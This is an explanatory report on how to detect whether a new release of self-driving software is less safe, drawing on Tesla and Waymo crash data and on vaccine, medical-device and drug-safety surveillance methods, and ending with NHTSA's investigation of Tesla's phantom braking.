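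An MIT study of 28 cars, nearly all Teslas, had found that 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30% of other miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. In SHRP 2, the large US study of everyday driving, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. If f is Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, its overall rate is therefore

0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 1.07 × f

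In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's overall rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, with estimated rates of 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. If 28% of its miles had been on freeways, as in the SHRP 2 data, its overall rate would have been 38.6. The same adjustment barely changes the rate without Autopilot, from 48.8 to 49.5, so Autopilot's rate goes from 51% lower to 22% lower. Over all 11 quarters, the adjustment shrank the average gap from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot had the higher rate.

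The 10% advantage depends on the estimate that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways. If they were 2.3 times as dangerous, the advantage would disappear, and if they were three times as dangerous, Autopilot would be 19% worse. The ratio depends on which crashes one counts. Tesla counted those that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall chose the SHRP 2 category that seemed closest, which includes many milder crashes. Airbag crashes alone were slightly more common on freeways in SHRP 2, which would leave Autopilot's advantage intact, but there were only about nine of them.

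Adjusting for road type may not remove all the bias. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, so even on freeways it may drive the easier stretches.

The developer's records can also change. Goodall (2024), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, found that Tesla had revised its past figures in January 2023 after discovering duplicate crashes, crashes that did not meet its definition and invalid mileage. Autopilot's crash rate rose by 42% between the third and fourth quarters of 2019 in the original figures, but by 24% in the revised ones. Someone looking for a bad release that autumn would have reached quite different estimates from the two sets of figures, and neither estimate would have pointed to a particular release because each quarter combined several versions.

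### Adjusting for place, road and time

The opening example has a simple remedy if the developer has recorded events and miles separately for each kind of road. The analyst applies the old version's rates to the miles that the new version drove:

expected events = (5 × 3.0) + (5 × 1.0) = 20

The new version had 24, or 20% more. This method, called standardisation, assumes that driving within each category is equally difficult in both periods. That would be wrong if the new version's city miles were mostly downtown and the old version's mostly suburban.

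Finer categories make that assumption more plausible but leave fewer events in each. Five cities, two road types and four periods of the day make 40 categories. A version with 55 injury crashes would average fewer than two per category, far too few to estimate a rate for each. Some categories would have no miles on the old version, for instance those in a city where service began after the update.

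Waymo's researchers get around this by using human crash rates, which come from far more crashes. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) combined police records for 2023 with official traffic estimates, kept only passenger vehicles, and calculated separate rates for freeways and other streets in several urban areas. In separate work, the same researchers weighted local human rates by how much Waymo drove in each part of a city. The result is the number of crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles.

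A human-driver benchmark is useful even when the goal is only to compare two software versions. Suppose the old version had 20 crashes where humans would have had 100, and the new version had 30 where humans would have had 120. The count rose by 50%, but the ratio to the human benchmark rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, so the new version is about 25% worse.

The adjustment for location can be large. In San Francisco, Waymo first operated without a driver in areas where the human crash rate was below the county average. After it began commercial service, its miles shifted to denser areas, and the human benchmark matched to where it drove rose to more than 30% above the county rate, according to Scanlon and colleagues in their paper on building scientific consensus. A fixed county benchmark would have made later releases look worse than they were. Separating freeways from other streets is not enough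 to correct for location, because human injury-crash rates on freeways range from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta.

Some errors in the benchmark cancel when an analyst compares two versions. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) warns against comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles, so the mistake makes human drivers look safer than they are. If the mistake lowers the benchmark by the same proportion in both periods, it doesn't affect the comparison between versions.

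The method's main assumption is that places and times that are more dangerous for human drivers are more dangerous for the software in the same proportion. Drunk and tired drivers raise the human crash rate late at night. If a robotaxi company shifts miles to those hours, a benchmark matched by time of day will rise, perhaps by more than the robotaxis' own risk, which would make the latest release seem to have improved. A benchmark that ignores time of day can make the release seem worse instead, since night driving may be harder for the software too. Only one of the 20 benchmarks listed in the *Stoplights* paper adjusts for time of day. The human crash rate also can't be used to estimate the software's risk in situations that are much harder for software than for people, such as roadworks.

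The benchmark is also out of date for a new release, because police data often take many months to appear, sometimes more than a year. An analyst judging an autumn release may have to assume that local traffic is as dangerous as it was in an earlier year.

### Comparing cars updated earlier and later

If some cars receive an update later than others, the analyst can use them to estimate what would have happened without it. The method is called difference in differences. Suppose half of a fleet gets a new version on 1 October and the other half gets it in November, and each half drives ten million miles a month:

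| | Events in September | Events in October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated on 1 October | 40 | 60 | +50% |
| Still on the old version | 30 | 36 | +20% |

In a plain before-and-after comparison, the update appears to have caused the whole 50% increase. Comparing the two groups only in October makes the update look even worse, because the updated group had 67% more events than the other group, but it already had more in September. The 20% increase in the group without the update suggests that conditions became more dangerous for both groups. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 to adjust for this leaves a 25% increase that might be due to the update.

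This correction makes the estimate less precise, because all four counts vary by chance. The 95% interval here runs from a 33% fall to a 134% rise. To detect a doubling with 80% power, the analyst needs about 225 events, compared with 55 for two groups that were alike from the start. A quick rollout leaves little time to collect that many. Even Waymo's mid-2026 fleet would have only about 18 injury crashes in a seven-week rollout.

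The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update, both groups' rates would have changed by the same factor. Choosing at random which cars to update first would justify this assumption, but developers often choose the order for other reasons. If a company starts with the cities that have just had the most incidents, some of them will improve anyway because part of their bad record was bad luck, and the update will look better than it is. If the company starts in Phoenix and San Francisco then has an unusually wet October, the rain will raise the incident rate of the cars without the update, which will also make the update look better than it is.

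Analysts can test the assumption by applying the same calculation to earlier months. If the two groups' rates diverged between July and August, when neither had the new version, they may have diverged in October for the same reason. Passing this test is only mildly reassuring, because with 30 or 40 events a month only a very large divergence would show up, and the groups could still diverge for the first time in October.

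In a rollout with many stages, an analyst might also mistakenly use the first cars updated as the comparison group for cars updated later. If the update's harm grows over time, perhaps because riders take the cars into more difficult areas, the early group's rate will keep rising and the later group will look safer by comparison. Using only cars that have not yet received the update as the comparison group avoids this problem, but fewer of them remain each week.

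In the Autosteer case, a natural comparison group was Teslas of the same models and years that never received Autopilot. Tesla had sold such cars, as Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out, but NHTSA didn't ask for their records. Their owners had chosen not to buy Autopilot and may have driven differently, but that matters less if both groups' crash rates would have changed in the same way over time without Autosteer. The comparison might have shown whether crash rates were falling for all Teslas.

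### Events the update could not affect

An analyst without a comparison group can use a negative control, which is an event that the update could not have caused or prevented but that responds to the same outside influences. One candidate is a driver hitting a parked robotaxi. Suppose a fleet's other crashes rise from 40 to 60 after an update, while crashes into its parked cars rise from 30 to 45. Both have risen by 50%, so busier streets or more complete reporting may well explain both increases. If crashes into parked cars had stayed at 30, those explanations would be less likely.

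Some researchers go further and use such events in place of mileage, an approach called induced exposure. A study of automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists used the number of times each car was hit from behind as a measure of how much it had driven, assuming that the braking system would not affect those crashes. But a later, larger study with real mileage found that cars with automatic braking may be hit from behind slightly less often. Scanlon and colleagues cite this example and conclude that induced exposure probably doesn't suit automated driving, because the software controls everything the car does.

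Being hit from behind is a particularly poor control for a robotaxi, since a release that makes the car brake more abruptly will cause more of these crashes. Being hit while stationary is better only if the car was properly parked. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) examines 1,477 crashes of automated vehicles and reports that the automated car was most often stopped or parked beforehand. That group can include cars that stopped in a traffic lane because their software could not handle the situation, and even when a car was parked, the software chose the space.

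Crashes into cars parked in the depot overnight avoid these objections, because the driving software has no influence on whether a parked car is hit. But these crashes don't reflect the effects of rain at rush hour or a new freeway route. The more certain it is that the software had no influence on an event, the less the event usually resembles the crashes that matter.

A narrow update allows better controls. If engineers change only how the car detects gates and chains, the update should not affect collisions with other cars at junctions, while traffic, weather and reporting still affect those collisions much as before. Few releases are that narrow, and even Waymo's school-bus correction included other changes.

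A negative control that stays the same doesn't rule out every confounder either. If the fleet starts driving past more schools, its school-bus violations may rise while crashes into parked cars, the negative control, do not. Dividing violations by the number of school buses the fleet encountered would correct for this.

### Studies that compare versions directly

Almost no public study from 2025 or 2026 compares one driving software release with another. The closest is Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which was meant to help insurers set prices in cities where robotaxis had little or no record. Its statistical model includes a separate effect on the crash rate for each software version, along with effects for the city and driving conditions. The data are 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA from June 2025 to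 April 2026 in four metropolitan areas.

After Jang corrected spelling differences, the reports contained only three version names, and one of them covered about 99% of the crashes. That name must therefore include cars with both the faulty school-bus release of August 2025 and the November correction. Comparing crashes by public version name can't reveal a regression between releases that share a name.

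The reports contain no mileage, so Jang estimated the miles driven in each city from Waymo's published totals, but does not describe a way of dividing those miles among software versions. In the fitted model, the dominant version's crash rate is about 14 times that of one of the rare versions. This is probably because very few cars were running the rare version, rather than because it was safer.

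Even the city figures are doubtful, because Jang allocated miles to cities according to their share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025, which gives too few miles to cities where the fleet had recently grown. Austin has the highest rate of reported crashes in Jang's figures, at 10.2 per million miles, but the lowest injury-crash rate in Waymo's own data. The two measures count different crashes, but underestimated mileage could also explain part of the discrepancy.

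Another approach needs no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for automated cars and human drivers, noting that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their miles. Comparing two releases the same way could show that crashes while turning made up a larger share under one of them. But it would miss a release that doubled every type of crash, because the mix would stay the same.

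Waymo has the records to make these comparisons itself. Scanlon and colleagues say that each version drives too few miles to be judged separately, and that it is hard to decide how large a change makes a new version. They describe several alternatives, including a rolling window that covers only the most recent driving, and recommend choosing the window before seeing the results so that nobody can pick the most flattering one.

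A rolling window combines miles from several releases, which gives it enough data for a stable estimate but also dilutes the effect of a regression in any one release. If a bad release doubles the injury-crash rate but accounts for only a tenth of the miles in the window, the window's rate rises by 10%. Detecting a 10% difference between two equally long windows takes about 2,700 injury crashes, or 20 years of driving at the fleet's mid-2026 pace.

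## Watching counts as they arrive: methods from vaccine safety

A rolling window can take years to collect enough crashes, and a bad release keeps causing harm in the meantime. Vaccine researchers have a similar problem, because millions of people may receive a new vaccine within months. They update a running count of cases every week, compare it with the number expected from past rates, and investigate once the gap exceeds a limit fixed in advance. A developer can monitor a release the same way, using the previous version's crash rate to calculate the expected count.

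### Observed and expected cases

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health organisations set up in 1990, links vaccinations to later diagnoses for about nine million people. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes why the Datalink began routine weekly monitoring in 2005. RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, came into use in late 1998. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it caused intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction, and later studies found that the risk rose more than twentyfold in the two weeks after vaccination. Over 500,000 infants had received a dose before the vaccine left the market. When researchers replayed old Datalink records as if they had arrived week by week, they detected the problem fairly easily.

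Each organisation sends only a few numbers a week, mainly how many people received the vaccine and how many then had each outcome, by age and sex. Researchers calculate

expected cases = past rate × current exposure

For a fleet, the exposure is the miles driven on the new version. If the previous version had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the new one has driven six million, the expected number of injury crashes is about four. The analyst can standardise this number by city and road type, as in a before-and-after comparison.

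### The maximised sequential probability ratio test

Weekly checks need a sequential test. The Datalink researchers first used one that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. It compares how likely the data would be if nothing had changed with how likely they would be under one particular increase, which the researchers must choose beforehand.

They found that this choice could reverse the conclusion. Suppose researchers expect 20 cases and observe 24. That count is about 1.5 times as probable if the risk has risen by 20% than if nothing has changed, but 29 times less probable if the risk has doubled than if nothing has changed. Data that slightly favour a smaller increase would therefore reassure researchers looking for a doubling.

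Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician, solved this by letting the data determine the size of the increase. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out the calculation. Let m be the expected number of cases and c the observed number. If the true rate is R times the past rate, the Poisson probability of c cases is e^(−Rm) × (Rm)^c / c!. Dividing this by the probability when R = 1 and taking the logarithm gives

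(1 − R) × m + c × ln(R)

This is largest when R = c/m, so the test statistic is

m − c + c × ln(c/m)

If c is no higher than m, the statistic is zero. With four cases expected:

- Eight observed cases give 4 − 8 + 8 × ln(2) = 1.5.
- Twelve observed cases give 4 − 12 + 12 × ln(3) = 5.2.

An alarm sounds if the statistic reaches a threshold. Kulldorff and Silva publish exact thresholds that limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% over the whole period of surveillance:

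| Expected cases by the end of surveillance | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 3.47 |
| 20 | 3.63 |
| 50 | 3.82 |

Longer surveillance needs a higher threshold because it gives more opportunities for a false alarm. If surveillance will end when 20 cases are expected, then at the point when four are expected, it takes 11 observed cases to raise an alarm. An ordinary one-sided test, used only once, would need nine. Twelve cases would therefore raise an alarm under both methods, while eight would not be enough for either.

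A single case can trigger an alarm if it occurs very early, before the expected number of cases reaches about 0.01. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring at least three to six cases before an alarm. With a minimum of three, the threshold for surveillance up to 20 expected cases falls to 3.29, and the chance of detecting a doubling of risk rises from 92% to 94%. A robotaxi operator could use this rule for injury crashes, but it would investigate a first death anyway.

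### How quickly the test would detect a bad release

At its mid-2026 mileage and crash rate, Waymo's fleet would have about 2.6 injury crashes a week. Surveillance up to 20 expected crashes would take just under eight weeks. If every car switched to the new version on the same day and the old crash rate were known exactly, Kulldorff and Silva's calculations would give these results:

| True rise in the injury-crash rate | Chance of an alarm within eight weeks | Average time to an alarm, if one sounds |
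|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Almost 100% | 18 hours |
| Threefold | Almost 100% | 7 days |
| Doubling | 92% | 19 days |
| 50% | 45% | 23 days |

This is much faster than a 5% canary, which would need two and a half years to detect a doubling, but it exposes the whole fleet to the risk. If the rate doubled and the alarm came at the average time, about seven extra injury crashes would already have happened.

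Only one serious injury would be expected in 23 weeks of driving. Over that time, the test would have a 99% chance of detecting a tenfold increase, after about five weeks on average, but only a 19% chance of detecting a doubling. Vaccine researchers who need more cases can extend surveillance for months or years because the vaccine usually stays the same, but a carmaker will often have replaced the release by then.

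Continuing the count from one release to the next doesn't solve this problem. Suppose earlier releases had 40 crashes where the analyst expected 40, and the latest has 20 where the analyst expected 10. The latest release alone gives a statistic of 3.9, which exceeds the threshold of 3.63. The combined record of 60 crashes against 50 expected gives only 0.9. Restarting the test for each release avoids this dilution, but each test then has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. With seven releases a year, the annual chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% if no release changes the risk.

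### False alarms from a poor baseline

In practice, errors in the expected number have caused more trouble than repeated testing. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years in which the Datalink monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. Nine of the ten signals proved spurious.

The real one concerned a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who received it had seizures about twice as often as those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The excess was greatest seven to ten days after vaccination. After further analyses confirmed the excess, the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless their parents preferred the combined vaccine.

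If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 25 to 35 tests would produce only one or two by chance. Yih and colleagues attribute the spurious signals to several causes, including imprecise past rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups.

Better record-keeping can make a safer product look more dangerous. In early trials of the system, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although clinical studies had shown the opposite. Davis explains that seizure records had probably become more complete over time, which raised the count for the newer vaccine. A fleet would have the same problem if a release added a sensor check that recorded light contacts the old version missed.

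Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, measured how often comparisons with past rates raise false alarms. They tested the comparisons on 93 outcomes unrelated to the vaccines (negative controls) in four large US health databases. Depending on the vaccine and database, the comparisons wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of these outcomes. Adjusting for age and sex often helped, but 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40%.

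Bruised toes were one such outcome. Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, expected 3.4 cases in the four weeks after people received a swine flu vaccine, but found 14. The test statistic was 9.1, far above the analysis's threshold of 1.73. The vaccine almost certainly didn't cause the bruising, and more data would have strengthened the false signal. Schuemie and colleagues think vaccinated people tend to be more vulnerable to illness in general, so the population's past rate was too low a baseline for this group.

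Researchers can use negative controls to measure a method's typical error and then demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This calibration reduces false alarms to about 5%, but the method then misses more real harms. Good negative controls are scarce for cars, but a carmaker could test its method on periods when the software didn't change. It would pick arbitrary dates during the life of one release, pretend that a new version arrived on each, and count the false alarms. If a fifth of these imaginary updates set off an alarm, an alarm after a real update would be much weaker evidence of harm.

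Even an unbiased baseline is uncertain when it comes from one earlier release. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) notes that the standard test treats the past rate as known without error. The paper recommends a version that allows for uncertainty in that rate if the historical data are less than five times as large as the group under surveillance. An eight-week release would need that version unless the baseline covered about 40 weeks, which would probably include several releases.

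This uncertainty can greatly increase the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the old version was expected to have 18 injury crashes in seven weeks but happened to have 12. A shortfall at least that large has a 9% chance. An analyst who uses 12 as the baseline will expect too few crashes on the new version. Unchanged software will then look 50% more dangerous, and the chance of a false alarm will be about 30% instead of 5%.

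Late reports cause the opposite error. They make the newest release look safer than it is, because its injury count is less complete than the old version's. A robotaxi operator may learn of a crash immediately but not hear about an injury until weeks later. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Pfizer, describes Datalink studies that waited 12 weeks for records to become nearly complete. Waiting that long would solve the operator's problem, but the release might no longer be in use by then.

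### Mynx: comparing devices through a registry

When two products are in use at the same time, researchers can compare them with each other instead of relying on past rates. In *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017) used a national registry of heart procedures to compare the Mynx device, which seals the hole a catheter leaves in the artery, with similar devices. Among 73,124 Mynx patients treated between January 2011 and September 2013, 1.2% had a vascular complication such as bleeding, compared with 0.8% of matched patients given other devices (relative risk 1.59, 95% interval 1.42 to 1.78). The first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring, and data on another 48,992 patients confirmed the result.

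Doctors may choose different devices for different patients, so the researchers used propensity matching. They used 15 characteristics, including age, sex, diabetes and the urgency of the procedure, to estimate each patient's probability of receiving a Mynx. They paired each Mynx patient with someone who had a similar probability but received another device within six months. They repeated the matching and comparison every quarter and widened the confidence intervals to allow for the repeated checks.

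Much of the delay came from starting late. In *Impact of early surveillance on safety signal identification*, Majithia, Matheny and colleagues added earlier records and simulated surveillance from July 2009. The alert then came in the third quarter of 2010, a year earlier than in the original study. Doctors implanted 24,949 Mynx devices during that year. At the study's complication rates of 1.20% for Mynx and 0.73% for the alternatives, those implants caused about 117 extra complications.

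Majithia and colleagues estimate that withdrawing the device after the first alert might have avoided 952 to 1,035 complications. The estimate seems too high if doctors would have used another device instead, because the difference in rates implies only about 516 extra complications even among all 109,857 Mynx patients in the study.

A developer could match trips in the same way, pairing each trip on the new version with one on the old version in the same city, at the same time of day and in similar weather. This would work only while both versions were in service. The Mynx researchers had years of overlap and an outcome that affected about one patient in 100, whereas a robotaxi fleet may have a few weeks of overlap and one injury crash every 1.5 million miles.

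### Comparing each person with themselves

Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. In a self-controlled study, researchers compare each person's risk shortly after vaccination with the same person's risk at other times. Anything that stays constant, such as genes or long-term habits, cancels out. When Schuemie and colleagues analysed bruised toes this way, the apparent fourfold risk fell to 1.07 times, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.81.

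Researchers used this design to follow up a more serious signal. In late 2022, the Datalink detected a possible increase in strokes among people aged 65 and over in the three weeks after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster. US health agencies announced it in January 2023. *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines* reports that the signal faded over eight weeks and that no other monitoring system found it. The comparison group, people vaccinated 22 to 42 days earlier, seemed to have fewer strokes than people without the booster, which may have made the first three weeks look worse by comparison.

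Xu, Sy and colleagues (2024), in *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, studied 1,057 people who had received the Pfizer booster and had a stroke during a seven-month period. They observed each person for 204 days on average, so if the booster had no effect, about 21/204 of the strokes, or 109, would fall in the 21 days after vaccination. There were 103. Adjusted for season, the relative risk was 0.90 (interval 0.73 to 1.12).

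A carmaker could compare each car's crash rate before and after an update. For private cars, this would remove stable differences between owners, including differences between those who install updates early and those who install them late. It would help a robotaxi operator less, because a dispatcher can send the same car to different places each week. The operator might remove more of the variation by comparing each junction or route with itself before and after the update.

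The main difficulty is that an update's effect doesn't wear off. Any effect of a vaccine on strokes or seizures usually lasts days or weeks, so researchers can use time both before and long after vaccination as the control. A car keeps the new software until the next update, so all its control time comes from before the new software was installed, and anything else that changed afterwards can distort the result.

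Xu and colleagues adjusted for the season by including 3,049 people who had strokes but never received the booster. A fleet operator could similarly use a difference-in-differences comparison with cars still waiting for the update. But if the rollout were as quick as Waymo's 12-day correction in 2025, the whole mid-2026 fleet would have only four or five injury crashes during the rollout, too few to estimate a seasonal trend.

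A crash can also delay or prevent a car's update, which can bias the comparison, as in the Autosteer data. Vaccine researchers have the same problem when people postpone vaccination after an illness. Schuemie and colleagues excluded the 30 days before vaccination for this reason.

Errors in timing matter when there are few events. In an example from Silva and Maro, researchers compare the 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days. If the vaccine has no effect on risk, each case has a one in three chance of falling in the first period, so the chance that all four of four cases fall there is 1.2%. If a corrected record moves one case to the second period, three remain in the first, and the chance of at least three falling there is 11%. The same could happen if a car's corrected logs showed that it crashed an hour before its update rather than an hour after.

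Silva and Maro propose deciding in advance how many such errors to allow for and raising the alarm threshold accordingly. In their simulations, three misclassified events raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 18%, and allowing for three brought it down to 4%. The allowance also slowed detection. When there were no errors, detecting a doubling took an average of 78 events with the allowance, compared with 53 without it.

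### Tracking the error rate of a deployed model

A developer can also monitor mistakes that are much more common than crashes, such as failing to recognise a traffic sign. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a sequential test for this. It raises an alarm only if a model's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, and ignores changes in the data that do no harm:

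1. Before release, the developer measures the error rate on examples with known answers and calculates an upper confidence limit.
2. After release, it calculates a lower confidence limit for the error rate so far, using a method that stays valid however often it checks.
3. It raises an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the earlier upper limit plus the tolerance.

Suppose a model misreads 2% of 10,000 signs before release. A simple formula gives an upper limit of 3.4% on its true error rate, with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the alarm sounds when the developer can be confident that the current error rate is above 4.4%. The margin between 2% and 3.4% allows for uncertainty in the baseline, which the standard vaccine test does not account for. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe tighter limits for data with little variation, which is typical when errors are rare.

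The false-alarm guarantee holds even if driving conditions keep changing, provided the observations are independent. Successive camera images of the same sign are not independent, so the developer should count each encounter with a sign once. The test can be slow to detect a later rise in the error rate if conditions change, because it then tracks the average rate since monitoring began. If the rate is 2% for nine weeks and 6% in the tenth, the average is only 2.4%.

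The test requires knowing which of the model's answers were wrong. This information can arrive late or cover only some cases, but checking answers takes time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by combining a few verified answers with many judged automatically. Suppose a second model estimates that the car misread 3.0% of all signs. In a random sample of those signs, the second model finds errors in 2.8% and human reviewers find errors in 4.0%. The developer adds the 1.2-point difference to the overall estimate, giving 4.2%. The false-alarm guarantee does not depend on the second model's accuracy, though an inaccurate model makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on language models, using another language model as the judge.

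*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test that uses estimated errors instead of verified answers after release. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. This weakness is serious for a self-driving car, whose software may report as much confidence when it misses a school bus's stop arm as when it is right. Reviewers would need to check a random sample of all encounters with school buses, identified independently of the driving software, not just those the car recorded as difficult.

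## Complaints and incident reports without mileage

A regulator usually can't run the tests that vaccine researchers use, because it doesn't know how many miles a fleet drove on each software version or how many school buses the cars encountered. It does receive complaints, and NHTSA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) lists what the agency records for each one, including the vehicle identification number, the date, the car's mileage and speed at the time, any injuries, and the owner's account of what happened. The list doesn't include the software version, and one car's mileage isn't enough to work out how far the rest of the fleet drove. Carmakers separately tell NHTSA how many cars of each model and year they built, so the agency can calculate complaints per car, but not per mile or per release.

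Drug regulators have a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. Researchers therefore check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a particular drug.

### Comparing the mix of reports

Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about a new version of driving software and 600 about earlier versions:

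| | School buses | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 12 | b = 188 | 200 |
| Earlier versions | c = 6 | d = 594 | 600 |

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the standard formulas. The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 6% / 1% = 6

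The reporting odds ratio compares school-bus reports with all the others:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (12 / 188) / (6 / 594) = 6.3

The PRR and ROR are close when the event makes up a small share of reports. One common rule treats a combination as a signal, meaning a pattern that deserves investigation, if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and here it is about 15. Another rule requires the 95% interval to lie above 1. The interval for the ROR runs from 2.3 to 17, so the school-bus reports meet both rules.

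Ratios based on very few reports can be enormous by luck. Researchers deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls such ratios towards 1. A simple version appears in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a study of the side effects of cancer drugs. It first calculates how many reports to expect if the new version had the same mix as the whole database:

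expected = 200 × 18 / 800 = 4.5

It then adds a half to both the observed and the expected number:

(12 + 0.5) / (4.5 + 0.5) = 2.5

The ratio drops from 6 to 2.5 mostly because the comparison group is now all 800 reports, including those on the new version. Shrinkage contributes little here, since the ratio would be 2.7 without the added halves. It has a much larger effect on a single report where the analyst expected 0.05, cutting the ratio from 20 to 2.7.

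Researchers usually express the result as an information component, the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio, and look for a lower 95% limit above zero. The school-bus reports have an information component of 1.3 and a lower limit of 0.3, so they count as a signal. The single report has a slightly higher information component, 1.4, but its lower limit is −2.3.

A more complex method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to estimate how strongly to shrink each ratio. Its usual threshold is a lower limit of 2. The school-bus reports would probably fall below that, because even without shrinkage the corresponding limit is about 1.5. The same reports can therefore count as a signal under one convention but not another.

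### Why a ratio of 6 is not a sixfold risk

Cutroneo and colleagues stress that disproportionate reporting is different from risk. The ratio of 6 does not mean that the new version is six times as likely to pass a stopped school bus. Suppose the earlier versions were in service mostly over the summer and encountered 1,000 stopped buses, while the new one arrived in September and encountered 2,000. Both would then have six reports per 1,000 stopped buses.

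Improvements elsewhere can produce the same ratio. Suppose engineers fixed the jerky braking that had caused most of the other complaints. Over the same amount of driving, the old version might have had six school-bus reports out of 600, and the new version six out of 100. The ratio would again be 6, although the cars behaved no differently around school buses.

The opposite error, called masking, is more dangerous. Suppose the new version also brakes for shadows, and 1,000 drivers complain about it. The 12 school-bus reports are now 12 out of 1,200, or 1%, and the ratio falls to exactly 1. An analyst can guard against this by leaving out the most common complaint in both groups and recalculating the ratio. Like the comparison of crash types, the ratio still can't reveal a release that doubles every kind of incident.

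Drug researchers use these ratios mainly as a first screen for rare and unexpected reactions, and then read the individual reports. They have often drawn stronger conclusions from the ratios than a first screen can support. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a 14-item checklist, agreed on by 34 experts, that is meant to make published analyses more transparent. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* calls the checklist's value in reducing false positives speculative. A robotaxi operator can also look up each reported incident in the car's logs.

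### Who complains, and when

Publicity increases the number of reports. A driver who reads that other cars have the same fault may file a complaint about an incident from months earlier. Sorting complaints by incident date instead of filing date removes some of this effect, to the extent that drivers remember the date correctly.

New products also attract more reports than familiar ones, which drug researchers call the Weber effect. Drivers probably pay more attention to a car's behaviour just after an update, so it is fairer to compare a release's first weeks with the first weeks of earlier releases than with those releases' whole time in service.

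One incident can produce several reports, because NHTSA accepts complaints from owners, lawyers, insurers, police, safety campaigners and members of Congress. If the 12 school-bus reports described only four incidents, removing the duplicates would reduce the PRR from 6 to 2.1, the interval for the ROR would run from 0.6 to 7.5, and there would no longer be a signal.

Drivers often don't know which software version their car was running, and the vehicle identification number doesn't show it. An analyst who infers the version from the date will assign some reports to the wrong version during a rollout that takes weeks. If a quarter of the reports on the new version were put in the wrong row of the table, the PRR would fall from 6 to 4.3. Compulsory crash reports have a field for the version, but they don't cover incidents without a crash.

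Language models may also bias complaint data. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026), a study of complaints about financial companies, cites research by Sang and Bae showing that consumers increasingly use ChatGPT to draft complaints, and that these complaints are worded measurably differently. If car owners do the same, complaints may become more numerous and more alike for reasons unrelated to any software release.

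### Tesla's unexpected braking

In mid-2021 Tesla switched the driver assistance system in its Model 3 and Model Y from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Complaints about cars braking for no visible reason, often called phantom braking, began to rise that November. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation on 16 February 2022, covering an estimated 416,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. By the time NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation, it covered 695,000 cars.

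| Date | Complaints to NHTSA so far |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 99 |
| 16 February 2022, investigation opens | 354 (314 in the closing document) |
| 4 May 2022, first request for Tesla's data | 758 |
| 29 June 2026, investigation closes | 1,182 |

Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries. It judged the hazard low and closed the case without a recall, but said that doing so did not rule out a defect.

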